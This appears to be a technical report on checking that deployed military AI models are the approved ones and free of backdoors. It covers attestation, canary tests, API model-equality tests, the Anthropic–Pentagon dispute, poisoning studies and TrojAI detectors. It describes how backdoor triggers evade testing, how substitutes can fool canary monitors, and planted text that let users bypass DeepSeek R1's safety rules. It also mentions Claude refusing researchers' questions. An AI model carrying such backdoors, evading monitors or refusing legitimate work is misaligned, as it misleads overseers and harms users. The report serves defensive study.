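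Engineers designed the test to detect failing satellites. A spoofer transmits counterfeit versions of all the signals at once and makes every distance fit the same false position, so the residuals stay small. This is again false data of the form *Hc*. The assumption that was hardest to meet in a power grid is easy to meet here, because the satellites' orbits are public and anyone can calculate what a receiver at a given place should measure.

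Researchers from the University of Texas demonstrated the effect in 2013 on a yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's consent. They gradually replaced the real GPS signals with slightly stronger counterfeits that made the yacht appear to drift off course. When the crew corrected for the apparent drift, they steered the yacht away from its true course, and the navigation equipment raised no alarm.

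In the valley, spoofing would cause the three-kilometre error without altering any vehicle's software. Each vehicle calculates a truck's position from its own, so if spoofing moves the vehicles' own positions three kilometres further along the road, all three reports of the truck shift by the same amount. Spoofing can also give the wrong time to the many computers that set their clocks by satellite. The vehicles would then put false timestamps on their messages and protect them with valid tags.

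Authentication helps with navigation signals about as much as it does with messages. Military GPS signals are encrypted, and since July 2025 Europe's Galileo system has let civilian receivers check that its navigation data is genuine. An enemy cannot easily forge such signals but can record real ones and rebroadcast them a moment later. A receiver that accepts them will calculate the position of the enemy's antenna instead of its own and treat the extra delay as an error in its own clock. A good independent clock on the vehicle would reveal a long enough delay.

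A convoy can also detect false signals by comparing its vehicles' reported positions, which a single ship cannot do. Every receiver that accepts signals from one counterfeit transmitter calculates roughly the same position, wherever the receiver really is. If six vehicles that can see one another several hundred metres apart all report the same spot, the fusion node can treat the signals as false. To escape this check, the enemy would have to spoof each vehicle separately. Vehicles can check satellite positions against wheel rotation too, or against an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and turning without using radio signals. Inertial errors grow with time, so a spoofer who moves the false position slowly enough may keep the discrepancy within the expected error.

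In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah, and maritime-data companies that found false positions in its track blamed interference with satellite navigation. A jump in a ship's track is easy to recognise as false, but the crew still needs radar, landmarks or some other means of finding out where the ship is.

### The false warnings of June 1980

The best-documented failure of a military warning link occurred without enemy interference at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado. NORAD collected data from satellites and radars and sent its analysis to other command posts. It constantly sent filler messages to check that the lines were open. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros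 in the fields for the number of missiles.

The messages passed through a multiplexer, a computer that put the finished analysis into message form. One of its chips failed and began to replace zeros with 2s at random, in different fields and for different command posts.

At 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Strategic Air Command still sent its crews to their aircraft, and about 100 B-52 crews received orders to start their engines, according to *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987). The alert ended after three minutes and 12 seconds. On 6 June, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The false warnings came back,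 and the crews started their engines a second time.

The filler messages tested whether the line could carry a well-formed message, and a message with a 2 in it was as well-formed as one with a 0. A single wrong digit was therefore enough to turn a test into a warning. Borning points out that the messages also had none of the standard error-detecting codes. Such a code, or a MAC, would have helped only if a computer had calculated it before the message entered the multiplexer. If the multiplexer or a later machine had added it, it would have matched the wrong digits. NORAD's staff could not have noticed the error either, because they had no display of what their system was sending.

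People at the command posts recognised the error by comparing data. Hart and Goldwater list three grounds for that conclusion: the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The posts could check the sensors because the satellites and the newest submarine-warning radar sent their data directly to every command post as well as through NORAD. Most other radars reported only to NORAD, so the other posts had no second path for checking their data.

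GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists three changes. New software traced each message through its preparation to confirm that the output matched the input. A new display showed NORAD's staff the outgoing messages, and NORAD's commander now had to release every warning. NORAD also began testing its lines with ordinary communications messages, which had no field for missiles. In addition, it added a cyclic redundancy check, a value calculated from the message without a secret key, which detects accidental changes but not deliberate ones. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

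The random 2s were easier to recognise as false than consistent false data would have been. On 9 November 1979, someone had fed a test tape of a simulated attack into a NORAD computer connected to the live warning system. According to Borning, that alert lasted six minutes, about twice as long as the one on 3 June, and ten fighters took off. The comparison is only suggestive because the circumstances differed. But engineers had written the tape's scenario to resemble an attack, so its numbers would have agreed with one another much better than random digits. NORAD then built a separate test centre for $16 million to keep such data away from the live system.

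## Whether the running model is the approved one

The false warnings of June 1980 came from a failed chip, and a similar fault can corrupt the output of an unaltered detector. An intruder can also replace the detector's file, restore an old version with a known flaw, or change its weights (the numbers it learned in training) after it has loaded. To confirm that vehicle 17 is running the approved detector, engineers have to check the file, the computer that loads it and the copy in memory. If a model runs on a vendor's computers, engineers may be able to check only its answers.

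### Signed releases and inventories

A model release is usually a bundle of files. A language model needs weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. Someone who alters the tokenizer can garble the model's input without changing the weights. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, has therefore developed a signing format that covers the whole bundle. The signing tool hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model's files.

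*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the model-signing tool. It works with an ordinary pair of keys, with certificates, or with Sigstore, a service that links signatures to a named identity. In the example in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person verifying a model states which signer they expect. Without that step, a bundle signed by a stranger could pass verification.

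The armed force can add its own signature to a release after testing it, because the vendor's signature does not show that the force approved it. The vehicles can then refuse any bundle without both signatures. They also need a list of currently approved versions, because a detector withdrawn for a serious flaw still carries two valid signatures.

An opinion post published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends keeping an inventory of each model's owner, location and live version, the systems it can call, and the people who can change it or roll it back. It also treats prompts, retrieval indexes and wrapper code as parts of the model. By that standard, the inventory for the summary writer in the valley would include its standing instructions and document store, each with its own hash.

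An inventory can still be wrong, for example by naming version 8 of a model while the vehicle runs version 7. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common inventory formats, document a model's lineage but provide no cryptographic verification, as Sharif notes in an Internet-Draft (a proposal without the status of a standard).

### Measured start-up and attestation

A signature check is unreliable if malicious software performs it. In a measured start-up, each program hashes the next one before starting it. When vehicle 17 powers on, code fixed in the hardware hashes the boot program. The boot program hashes the operating system, which hashes the program that runs the detector, and that program hashes the model. A protected chip keeps the result in a register. Software can only extend this register with the hash of the next component, as in a hash-chained log, so the final value depends on every component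 and their order. A malicious operating system can add false hashes afterwards, but it cannot remove its own, which the boot program recorded before starting it. Engineers have to extend the chain to the model, because if they stop at the operating system, the register will hold the same value whichever detector the vehicle loads.

Remote attestation lets a monitor elsewhere check the register in three steps.

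1. The monitor sends the vehicle a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the register's value together with that number, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The monitor checks the signature and the number, then compares the register with the value expected for the approved software.

The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an answer that the chip signed before the intrusion. The monitor must also know which key belongs to which vehicle. Otherwise, a compromised vehicle 17 could forward the challenge to a clean computer and return that computer's answer. (A vehicle that has lost its radio link cannot answer at all, which is a separate problem.)

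Even an accurate answer describes only what the vehicle loaded. If the vehicle started at 06:00 and an intruder broke into the running operating system at 12:00, the chip would still sign the 06:00 value at 12:05.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing limits who can reach a model while it runs. The processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine and prevents the host's operating system and administrators from reading it. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most of a large model's arithmetic, extend this protection by exchanging encrypted data with the processor. They also sign an attestation of their own firmware and settings. The model's owner can withhold the key that decrypts the weights until the processor's and GPU's attestations both pass.

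The GPU's attestation does not identify the model, so software inside the protected virtual machine has to hash the weights and add the result to the evidence. The server that runs the language model may have these features, but the detector on vehicle 17 probably runs on a smaller chip without them.

Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in this hardware. In 2025, academic groups defeated the protection on Intel and AMD server processors by placing an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory. One group extracted keys used to sign attestations, which let it produce valid evidence for an unprotected machine, and showed that this could also undermine GPU attestation. These attacks need physical access, which the manufacturers say their products are not designed to resist. In early 2026, another group published a flaw in AMD processors that a malicious host could exploit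 without physical access, and AMD supplied a fix. A monitor should therefore check the firmware version in each attestation and reject versions with known flaws. Attestation from a guarded server room is also more trustworthy than attestation from a vehicle that an enemy could capture.

### Changes in memory

After the hash check passes, the program copies the weights into GPU memory, often converts them to a shorter number format, and works from that copy for days. The file's hash cannot reveal later changes to the copy.

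The effect of one wrong bit depends on its position. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to about 0.5005. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to 32,768, and a number that large can outweigh everything else the model calculates.

An attacker can cause such flips deliberately. Reading the same row of memory cells many thousands of times can disturb the electrical charge in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto used it to produce eight bit flips on an Nvidia A6000 workstation GPU, and named the attack GPUHammer. In one image classifier, a single well-placed flip reduced accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The attacker had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, which makes a server shared by several headquarters a more likely target than vehicle 17. In 2026, researchers reported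 using flips in the GPU's address tables to reach other programs' memory and, in some set-ups, to take over the host computer.

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flip, and it stopped the flips in the Toronto experiment. Owners of the A6000 have to switch it on. The researchers measured a slowdown of up to 10% and a loss of 6.25% of the memory. Several flips in the same word can still defeat the correction.

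Even when memory is correct, a defective chip can also return a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In 2021, Meta described a processor core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, yet gave the right answer for 1.1⁵². A general test could easily miss such a fault.

Measured rates of silent corruption are low, but they are rates of different things. Alibaba tested more than a million processors and reported in 2023 that about 3.6 in every 10,000 caused silent corruption. At that rate, there is a 1.4% chance that at least one of forty vehicles has such a processor. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 GPUs, it attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent corruption, or about one per 400 GPU-years. That would mean one every ten years across the forty vehicles. But Meta counted only faults that interrupted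 training and that someone traced, and its GPUs ran in cooled halls, without the heat and vibration of a military vehicle.

Repeated checks use processor time. If a processor hashes one gigabyte a second, hashing a 100-megabyte detector takes a tenth of a second, so a check every minute uses about 0.2% of one core's time. Hashing a language model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes 140 seconds, or nearly 4% of a core's time if the check runs hourly. Engineers need a separate approved hash for the converted weights because these differ from the file. A bit flip just after a check may affect up to a minute of pictures on the vehicle and up to an hour of summaries on the server.

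Hashing the weights cannot reveal faulty arithmetic. One way to detect it is to run every calculation on two chips, but this doubles the computation. Large matrix multiplications, which make up most of a model's work, can be checked with much less computation. If the chip returns *C* as the product *AB*, the monitor chooses a random vector *r* and tests whether *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the test needs about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the full product. The test has to tolerate rounding, so a small enough error can still pass.

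### Canary inputs

A canary input is a secret test input for which the approved detector's output is known. The monitor mixes canaries with the real pictures and checks whether the running detector gives the same outputs. This tests the whole chain, including weights, memory and arithmetic, but a mismatch does not show which part failed.

Suppose a substitute detector gives a different answer on a fraction *p* of inputs, and the monitor draws its canaries at random from the same kinds of input. The probability that *n* canaries all miss the difference is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To catch the substitute with 95% probability, this must be at most 0.05, so

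*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For a difference on 1% of inputs, this gives 298.1, so the monitor needs 299 canaries. If one picture in every hundred on vehicle 17 is a canary, and the camera takes one picture a second, the test lasts a little over eight hours. For a difference on 0.1% of inputs, the monitor needs 2,995 canaries and more than three days.

The formula fails if the canaries do not randomly sample the differences between the running model and the approved one. An intruder who installs a detector that never reports bridge-laying vehicles has chosen where the two models will differ. If one picture in 2,000 shows such a vehicle, a monitor needs 5,990 random canaries for the same 95% chance of detecting the substitution. A monitor that deliberately includes bridge-laying vehicles will catch it almost immediately, but someone must have thought to include them. A detector whose output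 changes only when a picture contains a secret painted mark may match the approved model on every canary.

Nearly identical canaries cause a similar problem, because three hundred frames from one video may amount to only a few independent tests. The intruder may also recognise the canaries, perhaps because the monitor reuses them or because they arrive by a different route from the camera's pictures. He can then send the canaries to a copy of the approved detector and everything else to the substitute, and the pipeline will pass every test.

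The approved model may also fail to repeat its recorded answers exactly. Suppose rounding makes the approved detector's answers differ from the record on 0.5% of canaries, while a substitute's differ on 1.5%. If one mismatch triggers an alert, a batch of 299 canaries will raise a false alarm 78% of the time. Using 1,600 canaries and alerting at 16 mismatches reduces false alarms to under 1% and still catches the substitute more than 95% of the time, but it makes the test more than five times as long.

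### Models behind a vendor's interface

The noise is much worse for language models that customers reach only through a vendor's programming interface, or API. These models normally choose each word at random from a set of probabilities, so the same question produces different answers. Setting the randomness to zero does not fully remove the variation, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions can therefore change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A server combines requests from several users, and the number of requests can change the order of its additions.

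In September 2025, engineers at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to an open language model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and received 80 different answers. After they rewrote the arithmetic so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected it, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the server ran more slowly. A customer could ask for repeatable answers like these in a contract. On an ordinary API, checking whether answers match exactly would mostly detect how busy the server was.

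The alternative is to compare distributions of answers. Gao and colleagues established this approach in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which treats the identity of a model as a two-sample statistical problem. The tester collects one set of answers from the approved model and another from the API, using the same prompts. If *k* measures how similar two answers are, *x* and *x′* come from the approved model, and *y* and *y′* come from the API, the difference between the models is

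*D* = E[*k*(*x*, *x′*)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where E means the average. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal in the long run and *D* is zero. Chance makes it vary, so the tester shuffles the two sets together many times and recalculates *D* for each random split. If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester rejects the claim that the models are the same.

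With about ten answers per prompt, the best test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 produced different distributions of answers from the weights Meta had released. These differences did not prove fraud, because a company may store the weights at lower precision to save money, which also changes the answers.

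*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It combined the test with a fingerprinting method that identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. Both methods found discrepancies in the models that one service sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5. According to the paper, a pass does not certify faithful service, since the test covers only the samples it evaluates.

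A military customer that tests an unchanged model daily at the usual 5% significance level will get about 18 false alarms a year. The customer also needs comparison answers collected from the approved model before any suspected change. A vendor that sends only one request in twenty to a cheaper model will shift the distribution of answers very little. Cai and colleagues compared verification methods in 2025 and found that tests based on text alone have difficulty detecting such partial substitution and reduced precision. The probabilities that a model assigns to each word provide stronger evidence, but many vendors do not disclose them.

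### Updates and tampering

The tests described so far can fail to distinguish an authorised update from a malicious replacement, because both change the hash, the register and probably some answers. Only a record made outside the model can establish whether a change was authorised.

Before an update, the approving office can sign a notice that lists the old hash, the new hash, the vehicles affected and the time of the change. The monitor then accepts the new hash on those vehicles from that time. If a vehicle loads a file with the vendor's valid signature but no matching notice, the monitor raises an alert because nobody has approved that file for that vehicle. The vendor may have sent a useful repair early, or an intruder may have stolen the vendor's key.

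Vendor-hosted models are harder to verify because the vendor can change them without sending the customer a file. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, point out that a provider can alter the model, its moderation rules or its conditions of access, and that even a beneficial change may affect which requests the model processes and the errors it makes. They argue that the state should control when a version changes and be able to pin it (keep it fixed) or return to an earlier one. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiments. Without a right to pin the version, the customer has no stable approved state to monitor. If the contract lets the vendor update at will, an authorised change may still surprise the officer who relies on the model.

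### The dispute over Claude

The Pentagon declared Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop contractual bans on using the model for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Much of the argument in court was about whether Anthropic could change Claude after delivery.

The Pentagon's case began with a memorandum by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. The US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes the memorandum in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. He also described a risk of "drift", in which Claude would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. In this report's terms, such drift would be a vendor-made change, because installed weights do not learn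 from new data unless somebody retrains them.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argues that once Claude is running in classified systems, the company cannot access it, see how staff use it, or disable or alter it. According to a company declaration that the district court accepted as unrebutted, Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software. It must train a replacement, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test before use.

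S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that at a hearing in March, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic could not alter a deployed model. The government conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update Claude on Pentagon systems without consent, though it said an audit was under way. Its later filings focused instead on the risk that Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" new version.

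The courts disagreed about the designation, partly because they applied different statutes. In August the district court ruled for Anthropic. It found it undisputed that the company lacked access to deployed models, and found that many other suppliers could also try to hide unwanted functions in an update. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design. The majority held that this statute does not require a bad motive. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

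The Pentagon and its contractors could have checked directly whether anyone had changed the model's weights by comparing a hash taken at delivery with regular hashes of the copy in service. Anthropic could allow this without revealing the weights. The contractor would also need to hash the surrounding software, including the component in the government version of Claude that records risk scores for prompts. Anthropic says that this component cannot intervene and that the company cannot see the scores, and a customer could test both claims.

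Checking for remote control requires other evidence. Firewall logs and a list of everyone with permission to change the system would show whether Anthropic had a route into it. Engineers could also cut every connection to the company and run Claude for a month. If Claude kept working, it would not depend on a regular signal from Anthropic, but it might still respond to a command sent after reconnection.

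None of this would catch a poisoned update, because it would arrive through the proper channel with a valid signature. The Pentagon could run the old and new versions on the same tasks, compare their answers and refusals, and keep the old version ready to restore. This comparison would expose a broad change in behaviour but could miss a flaw designed to stay hidden during testing. The same limit applies to other vendors' models.

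Version records can also help explain refusals. The appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This appears to be the episode the district court describes at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government version. If so, the refusals came from an unaltered model that was unsuitable for the work. A log that stored the model's version and hash with each refusal would have let investigators distinguish an unsuitable model from one altered after delivery.

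## Backdoors present before approval

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose the detector on the forty vehicles already ignored any bridge-laying vehicle with a small white triangle painted on its side when officials approved it. If the tests before approval never included the triangle, the backdoor is now part of the baseline, and the detector can pass every hash, attestation and canary check. A monitor might still reveal the backdoor by comparing the detector's output with radar or with another supplier's detector, since neither may share it. The practical risk depends on how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor and how well it stays hidden in tests.

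### Poisoned training data

An attacker with access to a model can insert a backdoor by editing its weights or architecture. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, identifies poisoning the training data as the most common method in the research literature. An attacker would poison the valley's detector by adding pictures of bridge-laying vehicles with the triangle and labelling them as empty road.

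Language models are exposed to backdoors because they learn from public web text, which anyone can write. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much poisoned text an attacker would need. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model.

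The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The trigger was the word "sudo", according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. The team trained 72 models, including repeated runs and extra runs that gave the smaller models half or double the standard amount of text.

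The researchers then compared each model's output with and without the trigger. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to implant the backdoor, but with 250, the trigger made models of every size produce gibberish. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The previous assumption was that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. In these experiments, the attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data.

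The experiment tested models with up to 13 billion weights, so ExecutiveGov and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a paper on threats to government AI, exaggerate when they extend this result to language models of any size. The 250 documents also only made the models produce gibberish, which an officer would notice at once. A backdoor that left bridging equipment out of an otherwise normal summary would be more useful to an attacker, but Souly and colleagues do not know whether it would need more documents. In separate experiments, they made one model switch from English to German and made others obey harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data.

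The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, but Reese and colleagues describe less reassuring results from other studies. In one, the effects of poisoning 0.1% of the initial training data outlasted later training for three of four attacks. In another, safety training failed to remove backdoors and sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

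Banerjee and Aarne also report a case outside the laboratory in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and the text later let users bypass the model's safety rules. They cite an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the case is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

### Triggers that tests miss

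Suppose officials test the detector on 100,000 pictures, and one ordinary picture in a million contains a white triangle on a bridge-laying vehicle. The test has about a 10% chance of including at least one such picture. Even then, the testers would see one missed vehicle among the detector's ordinary errors.

An attacker can make the trigger even rarer by giving it several parts. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that activates only when all the parts are present, including one that a developer's laboratory is unlikely to use, such as the name of a particular agency. The model would behave normally in the laboratory, but the backdoor could activate as soon as that agency deployed it.

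Souly and colleagues poisoned models to switch language or obey harmful requests when they saw a trigger, and the models rarely responded to phrases that only resembled it. This makes a backdoor harder to find, because fewer inputs set it off. Ordinary testing is therefore unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger by accident, so inspectors have to search for it.

### Searching a model for a backdoor

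IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI in 2020 to develop ways of detecting backdoors in AI models. In each round, research teams developed detectors using clean and backdoored models, and the organisers tested the detectors on models the teams had not seen. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

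The most successful method was trigger reconstruction. For the valley's detector, software would paste a small patch of pixels onto many pictures of vehicles and adjust it until the detector no longer reported the vehicles. A large enough patch can fool almost any detector, but if a tiny one works on nearly every picture, the model probably has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues list results for this method in 17 rounds, and the best AUC was above 0.9 in 15 of them. It was 0.96 and 0.93 in the two rounds on object detectors, the type of model on the vehicles.

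A language model accepts too many possible phrases for a direct search of this kind, so a detector called BAIT looks for the planted response instead. It tries each token in the model's vocabulary as the first token of a response and checks whether the model continues it with the same highly probable text after many unrelated prompts. BAIT achieved an average AUC of 0.98 in its developers' test on 125 models and 1.00 in TrojAI. But it relies on the backdoor producing a fixed text, so it would have nothing to find if a backdoor only removed bridging equipment from summaries.

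In weight analysis, inspectors train a simple classifier on the weights of many clean and backdoored models, then apply it to the new model's weights without running the model. This is fast, but it requires a large collection of similar models. One version scored 0.96 in the first object-detection round but 0.52 in the second, hardly better than guessing.

Inspectors can also examine activations, the intermediate numbers that a model calculates for each input. TrojAI researchers studied 40 language models with known backdoors. They averaged the activations for inputs that set off the backdoor, did the same for inputs that did not, and used the difference between the two averages to classify new inputs. At the best layer, the median AUC was 0.993. This test needs examples of the trigger, so it can detect when a known backdoor activates but cannot discover an unknown one.

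The final report gives no false-alarm rates for these results, and they can't be determined from an AUC alone. As a rough estimate, if the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.93 would catch about 67% of backdoored models at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If one model in a hundred has a backdoor, only about 12% of the models flagged at that threshold would be backdoored.

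Some of those false alarms would point to real weaknesses. Clean models can learn false shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans and report that they often caused false alarms.

The organisers took four detectors that had scored a perfect AUC of 1.00 on language models and tried them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. The worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. An attacker who needs only one success in many attempts could accept a less reliable backdoor that is harder to find. Reese and colleagues list AI agents and models with more than seven billion weights among the areas that TrojAI did not adequately cover. They regard the security of large language models as unsolved despite the perfect scores.

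### Provably undetectable backdoors

Better detectors may not fully solve the problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove two results about classifiers, which are models that assign each input to a category.

The first method applies to any classifier and assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse, exist. Most of modern cryptography rests on this assumption. The attacker adds a signature check that runs beside the original model and treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check changes the model's answer. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered and original models differ, and seeing earlier triggers does not help anyone make a new one.

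This proof covers inspectors who can only query the model. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights, although that person still could not produce a trigger. The attacker also needs precise control over the input, which is easier with a text file than with paint on a truck photographed through dust. Error-correcting codes can make the trigger tolerate some distortion.

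The second result applies when inspectors have all the weights and the training data, but it covers only two ways of training small networks with one hidden layer. The attacker uses the prescribed training method and data, and tampers only with the method's random numbers. The proof for one type of network assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the proof for the other relies on a different hardness assumption. Under these assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues do not prove this for the deep networks used in modern detectors and language models.

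A customer could defend against a backdoor without finding it by requiring proof that the developer followed the agreed training method and used random numbers that the developer did not choose. This adds a great deal of computation, and it does not help a customer who also relies on the developer to design the training.

The customer could instead add random noise to each input and average the model's answers over several noisy copies. This neutralises any trigger that changes the input much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and heavier noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

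Briefly retraining the delivered model is the least dependable of the three. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers as before and standard training does not change its weights.

Backdoors planted through poisoned data may be easier to counter. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If a training procedure can teach a model to recognise triggers from, say, 10,000 labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can use the same procedure to learn to recognise them too. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant triggers that such a defender could not learn to recognise.

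Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Three published attacks used sentence structure, writing style or word choice as the trigger. With 10,000 triggered examples, the defender's reconstructed rule misclassified 12% to 20% of new inputs, about the same as the backdoored model. The proof assumes the defender already has enough examples of the trigger, which the staff in the valley lack before an attack.

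### Looking for a backdoor in service

Monitoring in service can supply examples of a backdoor's trigger, because the attacker eventually has to use it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove limits on what an inspector can find without the backdoor key, but those limits do not cover the wrong answer that the trigger produces.

One way to look for a backdoor is to check the detector's misses for patterns. Suppose it normally misses one in ten of the vehicles that radar tracks. If six different vehicles with a white triangle pass and it misses all six, the probability that this is chance is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Even if the staff checked 1,000 features, the chance of at least one such coincidence would be only about one in a thousand. The calculation assumes that the six misses are independent, so six pictures of one muddy truck would not count. Even a real pattern may have an innocent cause,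 such as better camouflage in the unit that uses the triangle. If the enemy saves the trigger for a single crossing, there will be no pattern to find beforehand.

A second detector from another supplier could expose even a single use of the backdoor. If its developer trained it independently, it probably does not have the same backdoor, so it should still report the bridge-laying vehicle. However, two sound detectors would also disagree on some pictures. The forty vehicles take about 3.5 million pictures a day, so a 2% disagreement rate would give the staff about 69,000 cases to examine. They could start with those in which radar also shows a vehicle and the disagreement lasts several seconds.

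Models from two suppliers are not necessarily independent. Both suppliers may have started from the same public model, and backdoors can survive when a developer adapts a model to a new task. Two language models may also have been trained on the same 250 poisoned web pages. The contract therefore needs to require each supplier to disclose its model's starting point and training data.

If no second model is available, engineers can train "student" models to imitate the suspect one on ordinary inputs. The students may not learn a response to a trigger they never encounter, so differences between them and the original can reveal a backdoor. Reese and colleagues count this among the most successful methods when data is scarce.

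Logs help after someone discovers a trigger, perhaps in another country's copy of the same detector. Staff can then search old pictures for the trigger and trace the affected recommendations. They need the pictures themselves, because they cannot tell from a hash whether a triangle was present. At 200 kilobytes each, the pictures take up about 17 gigabytes per vehicle per day, which the vehicle can store until staff collect the data at its depot.

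A few examples may be enough to recognise a painted mark but not a more complicated rule. With 100 triggered examples, the defenders in Kaneko's study did little better than guessing, even though the rule depended on only one number in a list of 16. A signature-based backdoor would be different, because the altered model has to contain the public key used to check the signatures. Engineers who found the key could use it to identify every past trigger in the log, but they still could not create a new one.

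## Drift in a model that nobody has altered

A detector with no backdoor, running from the approved file on sound hardware, can still become less accurate because its weights stay fixed while the valley changes. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, from the manual of an open-source library for checking image data, lists changing seasons, ageing sensors, new missions and different targets as causes of drift. It says plans for any system with a long service life should assume these changes will happen. Seldon's *Drift Detection* explains that test results predict accuracy in service only while the process that generates the inputs and the correct answers stays the same.

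### Inputs, classes and the relation between them

Let *x* be a picture and *y* the correct answer for it, such as "tank", "truck" or "empty road". DataEval's *Drift* defines drift as a change in the joint distribution *P*(*x*, *y*), which gives the probability of each combination of picture and answer. This distribution splits in two ways,

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) *P*(*y*|*x*) = *P*(*y*) *P*(*x*|*y*),

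where *P*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the answer is *y* when the picture is *x*.

A change in inputs means that *P*ₒₗ𝒹(*x*) ≠ *P*ₙₑ𝓌(*x*). In the valley, for example, snow changes how a truck looks in a picture. The correct answer is still "truck", so the relation between picture and answer has not changed, but a detector trained in summer may recognize the truck less reliably.

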